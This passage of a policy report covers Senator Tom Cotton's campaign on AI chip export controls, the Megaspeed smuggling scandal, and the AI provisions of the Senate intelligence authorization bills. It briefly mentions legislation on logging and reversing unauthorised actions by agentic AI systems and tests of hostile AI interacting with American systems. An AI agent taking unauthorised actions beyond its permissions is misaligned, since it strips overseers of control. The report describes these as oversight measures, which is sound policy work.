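Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote the MATCH Act to restrict chipmaking equipment. It would ban the sale or servicing of the most essential tools anywhere in China, except at plants that American or allied companies control. It would also extend American controls to foreign-made tools if allies had not made progress on matching rules within 150 days (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). The April 2026 announcement listed Jim Risch and Chuck Schumer as co-sponsors, but not Cotton.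 Cotton agrees with at least the general aim, since he asked Lutnick in July for strict controls on the same kind of equipment (Cotton, 2026).

Presenting a restriction as the president's own policy lets Republicans vote for it without opposing Trump. But this left Cotton with little to say when Trump changed the policy.

### The letters to Lutnick

Cotton found it easier to complain about smuggling because nobody in the administration defended it. On October 13, Cotton (2025) asked Lutnick to investigate Megaspeed, a Singapore company he described as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government.

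He took his evidence from an investigation The New York Times had published four days earlier. By his account, Megaspeed began receiving billions of dollars' worth of chips after an American company met one of its executives, a former reporter for Chinese state media. The purchases made up nearly 2 per cent of the American company's worldwide data-centre sales for the year. The chips took a complicated route through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under American sanctions. Megaspeed's offices in Malaysia and Singapore were nearly empty, and the few employees there rarely saw the executives, most of whom were based in China. American officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre.

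This evidence does not prove that Megaspeed sent chips to China, since a boxed chip may be awaiting either installation or onward shipment. But it was easily enough to justify an investigation, which is all Cotton requested. He asked Commerce to look at Megaspeed's ownership and its ties to American chip companies, not to put it on the Entity List, the government's export blacklist.

Cotton also wrote that smuggling "undermines the President", and he cited a social media post by Trump as support for export controls.

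On October 30 Cotton (2025) wrote again about Malaysia, which he called a "high-risk transshipment point". The letter is friendlier and more practical. He credited Malaysian officials with tightening their rules, and suggested that Washington help them find out who really owns Malaysia's many new data-centre companies. He also proposed that the government work with "willing industry partners" to put anti-diversion software on chips bound for Malaysia, and give those chips faster customs clearance. This would have been a voluntary trial of measures his Chip Security Act would require. He quoted a passage in Trump's AI Action Plan that instructs Commerce to explore location verification, so he was asking Lutnick to do something the White House had already ordered.

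In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, including a co-founder, with smuggling (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026). On March 20 Cotton and Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor of the Chip Security Act, wrote to Lutnick about the case (full text in Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, 2026). They said the indictment described billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips going to China through a shell company. To deceive auditors, the smugglers allegedly built dummy servers and used hair dryers to move the labels from the real servers to the dummies.

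If the charge is true, it is a good argument for Cotton's version of the bill over the House committee's, which would accept on-site audits. A mislabeled dummy server could fool an auditor who relies on labels, but it could not sign a message with a real chip's secret key.

Cotton and Huizenga also listed other cases, with evidence of varying strength. Singapore had charged three people with falsifying paperwork for Nvidia chips. Megaspeed had imported more than $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, but was only under investigation. The claim that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips came from an unnamed American official. They also quoted two of Lutnick's subordinates. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had said the smuggling his staff caught might be "just the tip of the iceberg", and David Peters, the head of export enforcement, had testified that smuggling was going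 on. Commerce and Cotton therefore agreed that smuggling was a real problem but differed over the remedy. The two lawmakers asked Lutnick to start requiring technical anti-diversion measures without waiting for Congress.

Cotton's July 2026 letter was mainly about Chinese AI models. The Commerce Department did not respond when Semafor asked about it for the article *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*.

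### Megaspeed and the Nvidia scandal

Megaspeed became famous in November 2026 because of a former executive, Alice Huang, whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, resigned after news of their affair, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026). Trump had pushed for his return. Cotton said the controversy was "not resolved because Jensen Huang has his job back" and that Congress had "much to investigate" (Political Wire, *Tom Cotton Says 'Congress Has Much to Investigate'*, 2026).

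By then, the Commerce Department had released an interim final rule, in mid-November, to close a loophole in the controls on AI chips. An agency can put this kind of rule into effect before considering public comments. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

On November 19, House lawmakers published Commerce Department data on licensed sales. From the start of 2026 to May 11, the department approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD AI chips directly to China. More than 260,000 of them, over 30 per cent, were for companies the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military firms, and some were for a company tied to Megaspeed and Alice Huang, according to *Top Republican Senator Says Lutnick Ignored His Warnings on AI Chips Smuggled* (Faisal, 2026).

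These approvals are separate from smuggling. A chip that goes to the buyer named on its licence is a legal export, even if the licence was unwise, and location tracking would only confirm that the chip had arrived in China. If the sales were a mistake, the remedy is a stricter licensing policy like the one the SAFE Chips Act would impose. Trump, as well as Lutnick, is responsible for the present policy.

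### Cotton's charge against Lutnick

The day after the figures came out, The Wall Street Journal published an interview in which Cotton said that Lutnick and his deputies had ignored his letters and warnings for more than a year. If Lutnick had wanted his support, Cotton said, "perhaps he should have responded to my many letters". He said Commerce had declined to blacklist Megaspeed and had held off tightening export limits, partly to avoid complicating trade talks with Beijing. Faisal reports that Cotton did not call for Lutnick's dismissal. Cotton did advise Trump that if the president lost confidence in Lutnick, he should nominate a successor quickly, while Republicans still controlled the Senate.

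Cotton said on CNBC on December 3 that he had written Lutnick "three different letters" in 2025 and "never heard a word" about what Commerce was doing to prevent diversion or remote access, according to Raw Story's *'Wow'* (2026). Only two of his published letters from that year, both from October, concern chips. He may have sent another privately, or he may have been counting a May 14 letter, also published by his office, that urged Lutnick to ban sales of TP-Link networking equipment.

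The published chip letters do not mention remote access, or renting time on chips abroad. Commerce also has its best excuse on this part of the complaint. ARI's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) points out that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 does not explicitly let BIS regulate such rentals. It cites a report that the Chinese company Tencent, which is barred from buying Blackwell chips, had gained access to 15,000 of them through a Japanese cloud provider without breaking the rules. Congress may have to change the law if Cotton wants to stop this.

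In the same interview, Cotton rejected the idea that the United States should want China "hooked" on American chips, an argument administration officials had used to defend the H20 sales. This was about as close as he came to criticising the licensing policy itself. He said China was "not a free market economy" and that nobody would sell it America's best stealth fighters. Asked whether he would follow the investigation into the Trump administration if it led there, he said he would, "without question".

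Cotton told "60 Minutes" on December 6 that "something went badly wrong inside the Department of Commerce" and asked why "nothing really" had happened until the scandal reached the headlines. He said he did not want to jump to conclusions about what had gone wrong (Political Wire, *Tom Cotton Warns Commerce Chief Howard Lutnick*, 2026). He was also frustrated by the slow investigation of a suspected chip smuggler, according to Raw Story's *'Something went badly wrong'* (2026).

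### The replies

Commerce did not answer the Journal's request for comment. Faisal reports that Commerce and the Justice Department had said earlier that officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, well before Cotton asked for an investigation in October 2025, and that Justice was leading the criminal investigation. This is good evidence against the claim that Washington did nothing about Megaspeed until the scandal broke. It may also explain why Commerce did not comment, since officials seldom discuss open criminal cases.

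This answer is weaker on the question of delay. The inquiry began before Lutnick took office, so he could have acted on the suspicion from early 2025. A criminal case does not by itself stop Commerce from adding a company to the Entity List, although prosecutors sometimes prefer not to alert a suspect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner, according to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026). Trump said on the day of the Journal interview that he still had confidence in Lutnick.

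Nvidia says it voluntarily stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, when Megaspeed was not on the Entity List and Commerce had sent no "is informed" letter, the formal notice that a company needs a licence to supply a particular customer. The sales stopped four months before Cotton's letter and a month after Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, so the company had at least some reason to suspect a problem. House committees questioned Jensen Huang for 11 hours on December 1. According to the Republican majority's summary, he could not recall or did not know why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

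In his prepared statement that day, Huang said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Huang later accepted under oath that somebody had diverted some Nvidia chips there. The two statements, both reported by Gioino, are compatible because someone other than Megaspeed could have diverted the chips. Cotton finds Huang's professed ignorance hard to believe, and said on CNBC that Huang could not be both the only person able to run Nvidia and "totally clueless" about its customers. That argument justifies questioning Huang further, but it isn't evidence that he knew.

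Attorney General Todd Blanche has said investigators have no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia so far, and nobody has established wrongdoing by an official either. In the most serious allegation, four people familiar with Commerce's enforcement arm told CBS News that dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips had stalled. Lutnick's spokesman called claims that he had interfered in cases "completely false", according to VoteWiser's *Tom Cotton says Howard Lutnick must answer questions on Nvidia probe*.

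Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17. Cotton wants him to explain why the Megaspeed inquiry took so long and why so little seemed to happen before November, but Cotton does not sit on that committee, so other senators will have to ask. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, has told Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro and has requested a list of every "is informed" letter BIS has sent since January 2025. The list should help show whether the government ever formally warned Nvidia about Megaspeed. If the government did not, Jensen Huang's defence is stronger and Lutnick will have more to explain.

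## AI in the intelligence agencies: what Cotton's committee wrote

Cotton has more direct influence over the intelligence agencies' own use of AI than over chip exports. His committee has approved two yearly intelligence bills since he became chairman. One became law in December 2025, and the other, from May 2026, has a title on AI. Cotton's name is on both bills, but the people known to have written their AI provisions are mostly Democrats.

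### How the committee writes its bill

The committee begins with a joint draft from the chairman and vice chairman. Members propose amendments, and the committee adopts most of them in one block by voice vote and holds roll calls on the disputed ones. The chairman then reports the result to the Senate on the committee's behalf, so Cotton is the only senator named at the top of each bill, regardless of who wrote its provisions.

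The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) names the author of each amendment. The committee approved the bill on July 15, 2025, by 15 votes to 2, with the Democrats Ron Wyden of Oregon and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico against. A block of amendments included 18 from Cotton alone, on subjects such as reform of the intelligence director's office, the wealth of China's leaders, Chinese investment in Brazilian farming and Iranian plots to kill Americans. None of those 18 was about AI. Mark Warner, the vice chairman, wrote all five AI amendments. They match the bill's five AI sections, so the joint draft probably had no AI sections before they were added.

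The ban on DeepSeek, which Cotton had wanted since February 2025, seems to have come from the U.S. House of Representatives. A 2025 House intelligence bill had a section on it, but the bill Cotton's committee reported did not. He may still have argued for it when the two committees negotiated the final text.

### AI in the 2026 act

Warner's proposals changed a good deal before the act became law.

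| Warner's amendment | What the final act did |
|---|---|
| A research test-bed at the NSA | Left it out; section 6601 orders guidance on preventing theft of AI |
| White House rules on buying AI, extended to the intelligence agencies | Section 6602, on buying, sharing and evaluating AI |
| Requirements for "high-impact" AI systems | No section of its own |
| The agencies' AI policies, extended to publicly available models | Section 6603, for public models hosted in classified environments |
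| Revised guidance on examining a model's training data | No section; a nonbinding passage in the accompanying statement |

Section 6601 requires the NSA to identify weaknesses that could let hostile states steal or sabotage advanced AI, and ways to defend against such attacks. The text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) sets no deadline and does not require companies to follow the NSA's guidance.

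Section 6602 is partly meant to keep intelligence agencies from paying for the same AI twice. By December 18, 2026, the intelligence community's chief information officer must identify AI systems that other agencies could reuse with little modification. Each agency must then adopt a policy of sharing the code and model weights, where secrecy allows. If the NSA had paid for a Farsi translation model, for example, the CIA should normally be able to use it. Agency heads must also track how well their AI performs, on criteria including efficacy and lawfulness, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025).

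The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* gives more detail on what tracking should involve. The two committees think an agency should at least record where a system's training data came from, if that information is readily available, and test the system in real-world conditions. The agency should also set conditions for retraining or retiring the system, and keep monitoring it after awarding the contract.

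Section 6603 requires testing standards in proportion to risk for common uses such as machine translation and object recognition. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* gives one reason for such tests: a model that misreads a non-English text could flag innocent people as security threats. The act leaves the agencies to decide how accurate a translation model has to be before an analyst may rely on it. Section 6603 also requires standards for a secure computing environment where agencies can try a model before they acquire it. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, nothing in the section authorises an intelligence official to make a vendor alter a model to favour a particular viewpoint.

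Intelligence agencies face limits on collecting information about Americans, and the data used to train a large model may contain a lot of it. Warner's amendment would have clarified that examining this training data should not determine whether using the model counts as "collection", presumably out of concern that agencies would otherwise avoid looking. The explanatory statement says only that agencies should seek to evaluate training data and, where practicable, avoid public models whose vendors obtained information on Americans unlawfully.

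One Republican amendment on technology became law. Todd Young of Indiana had proposed a strategy for intelligence on critical and emerging technologies, and section 6623 of the act required one within 60 days. The strategy must cover sharing this intelligence with other departments, including those responsible for export controls.

### The 2027 bill: help for AI companies

The committee approved S. 4615, its bill for 2027, on May 20, 2026, by 14 votes to 3. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, joined Wyden and Heinrich in opposing it. Title VII contains 11 sections on AI, most of which include deadlines.

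Section 701 would have the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center run a three-year pilot programme to share intelligence with AI developers. For instance, the NSA might warn a company that a foreign group was querying its model to build a copy. The NSA would remove details that could expose its sources, or share them only with company employees who have security clearances. The companies could use the information only against malicious foreign activity. The NSA could not use the programme to set standards for AI development, nor could it exclude a company from it because of the company's political views.

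The pilot is open only to developers and operators that serve an intelligence agency or the Defense Department, so it would exclude other laboratories even if their models were equally likely targets for theft. The Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the bill partly fills this gap by directing counterintelligence officials, including the FBI's, to brief AI vendors and researchers more widely. The committee also favours faster security clearances for leading AI vendors and researchers.

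Section 704 revives the test-bed that dropped out of the 2026 act. Academic and private researchers would get subsidised access to a secure environment where they could test companies' models before release, if the companies agreed. The NSA could restrict what the researchers published, but only to protect classified or proprietary information. The agency would then give the companies voluntary advice on preventing foreign hackers or weapons designers from misusing the models. The section directs the NSA to draw on resources from Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on returning to office, so it may reuse old text.

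Section 710 would give the NSA 90 days to report whether the government's procedure for handling security flaws works for AI systems. Under that procedure, when an agency finds a flaw in a product, officials decide whether to tell the maker or keep it secret for spying. The NSA would also have to tell Congress how many flaws AI is finding in information systems generally, and whether the case for disclosure changes as attackers find flaws faster.

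### Rules for the agencies' own AI

Sections 702 and 706 concern intelligence that helps the United States decide whom or what to strike. Section 702 gives the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to review the relevant AI policies and 90 days to review the actual workflows. A report to Congress, due within 180 days, would have to cover which tools the agencies use, how much autonomy the tools have, and whether a person must check their output before it goes out. It would also have to include whether users learn about a tool's limits, such as the date its training data ends.

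Section 706 requires labels on files produced with AI. If an analyst used image-recognition software to find missile launchers in satellite photographs, the resulting file would have to state that AI was used, name the system and its task, and give a contact who could answer questions about it. The label would have to stay visible to everyone who later worked with the file on an intelligence community system, including military staff. The section does not clearly require the label to remain if someone copies the file to a military system outside the intelligence community, where an officer planning a strike might well see the file.

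Section 703 mainly concerns agentic AI systems, which choose the steps towards a goal and can carry them out directly on computers or data. The Director would have a year to review whether the agencies' systems for checking identities and permissions can cope with such agents. The review would include whether investigators could trace everything an agent does to a cleared person it was acting for. Until the review was complete, no outside department could use intelligence community information in an agentic system. If the Commerce Department wanted an AI agent to search intelligence reports for signs of chip smuggling, it might have to wait a year. The section does not place this restriction on the intelligence agencies' own agents. The later guidance would have to consider logging agents' actions and providing ways to reverse unauthorised ones.

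Section 705 would give the intelligence committees advance notice of "novel" uses of AI. These include capabilities missing from an agency's inventory, uses that break a restriction in the inventory, and uses that executive-branch policy classes as high-impact. The first classified report would be due after 90 days, with another every 180 days until October 2032. For each use an agency was considering for the coming year, the report would have to describe the risks, the testing done and still needed, and any expected increase in cost. The committees could object or try to cut funding, but they would have no veto. An agency could also think of a use just after one report and deploy it before the next.

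Section 711 would bar models that a court has found to have generated child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, and models that fail a federal standard on such content. Agencies could keep a barred model if they added adequate safeguards or issued a waiver for national security or research.

### Research and export licences

Sections 707 and 708 assign research to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the intelligence community's research agency. It would study how the agencies' own AI could contribute to an accidental escalation with another country, for example by misclassifying an image when nobody has time to check it. It would also run isolated tests with frontier models to see what happens when a hostile AI system interacts directly with an American one. The research could start as late as 90 days after enactment, but Congress would have to be briefed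 within 180 days, so the findings might rest on only three months of work.

Section 709 matters more for Cotton's campaign on chips. It would require the Director of National Intelligence to send the president and the intelligence committees a risk assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an AI export. The assessment would cover the recipient country's own export controls, its dealings with China and Russia, the likely uses of the technology, and the damage if someone passed it on. The same requirement would apply before the United States joined an AI agreement with a foreign government. The committee wrote in its report that it knew of no formal mechanism for getting such an assessment to the president and Congress before an important export, and that a bad export decision is hard to reverse.

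Section 709 covers advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment and "any United States-origin model weights". If BIS later relaxed its limits on chips, the chips it released would still count as AI technology under the section, but the Chip Security Act's tracking would no longer apply to them. The section exempts no country and sets no minimum quantity, so even a small licensed shipment to an ally would need an assessment. Many such licences would either slow exports or make the assessments perfunctory. The effect of a late assessment is also unclear, because the section places the duty on the Director and does not expressly forbid Commerce to issue the licence without one.

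Two sections outside the AI title also relate to chips. Section 606 would set up an intelligence community counterintelligence office inside the Commerce Department to help protect the department from foreign spies. The committee approved this six months before the Megaspeed scandal. Section 807 would forbid anyone to charge, collect or pay a fee for the award of an export licence. It looks like a response to the government's share of revenue from chip sales to China, though lawyers could dispute whether that share is a fee.

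### Whose priorities are these?

The committee adopted 22 amendments to the 2027 bill in one block, but this time its report does not name their authors. Senators have claimed some of the AI provisions. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, credits the Arizona Democrat with the measures on targeting, labels, novel uses and both research projects, which correspond to five of the 11 sections. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, wrote in the committee's report that he had championed the measures on the spread of AI technology to adversaries, presumably meaning section 709, the part of the title closest to Cotton's concerns. The test-bed comes from Warner's 2025 amendment. Cotton could have contributed to the remaining sections through the joint draft, but there is no public evidence that he did.

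Cotton's statements suggest other priorities. When the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) announced the bill, he praised its ban on purchases from adversaries like China and its review of property deals near intelligence sites. He said the most important thing was returning the agencies to their core mission, "the collection of clandestine foreign intelligence". In the same announcement, Warner said the bill improved both support for the agencies' use of AI and oversight of it. He also welcomed its ban on "pay-to-play" national security transactions, which Cotton did not mention. The two had divided the subjects in much the same way when the 2026 act passed.

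Cotton wrote additional views in the committee's report, and four other Republicans signed them. He does not mention AI there either. He argues that intelligence agencies strayed into domestic matters under Biden and should stick to foreign threats, and he supports closer intelligence sharing with Israel. AI may help with at least one of his projects. In 2025 he wrote an amendment on processing the records of the Church Committee, the Senate's 1970s investigation of intelligence abuses, and in the 2027 report the committee supports the CIA's use of AI to declassify those records faster.

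None of this shows that Cotton opposed the AI provisions. Republicans held nine of the committee's 17 seats and used that majority to defeat two of Wyden's amendments in May, so Cotton could probably have kept most of the AI sections out. Instead, he voted for a bill that included them. Most likely, he regards AI mainly as a contest with China and was content to let Democrats write the rules for the agencies' own use of AI.

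The bill's opponents did not object to Title VII. Wyden and Heinrich said they voted against the bill because the committee had denied debate on certain classified activities that they also found troubling. Wyden separately criticised the bill for ending Senate confirmation for several intelligence posts and omitting whistleblower protections. He called the new office at Commerce "a wrongheaded and unnecessary expansion of the Intelligence Community".

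### The House bill and the final text

The House Intelligence Committee approved its own bill in July 2026. Its chairman, Rick Crawford, is an Arkansas Republican like Cotton, but he put AI at the centre of his announcement, citing a "particularly strong focus on the global AI race". The committee says the bill would significantly increase funding for using frontier models in intelligence and cyber missions. It would also expand the role of the NSA's AI security centre. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* notes that the unclassified text gives no figures for the extra money.

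The House therefore puts more public emphasis on getting AI into use, while the Senate puts more on controlling how agencies use it. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the Senate committee's spending decisions are in a classified annex and could also include money for AI.

The House bill would also create a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community. Biden's intelligence director had appointed one, but Federal News Network reported that no statute established the post and that it was unclear whether anyone held it. The 2026 act already gives this officer duties, and section 703 of the Senate's bill would add more, including a review of how agencies test AI. The two bills fit together well here, since the Senate bill's duties need an officer to carry them out.

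S. 4615 has been on the Senate's calendar since May 20. Its most likely route into law is the defence bill, as it was for the 2026 act. The House passed its defence bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's version was stalled, MeriTalk reported. It will not be clear whether the final defence bill includes an intelligence act, or which AI sections remain, until negotiators release the text. Negotiators have already dropped the test-bed once. If Congress does not pass S. 4615 in some form before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse, and a committee with a Democratic chair will decide whether to revive it.
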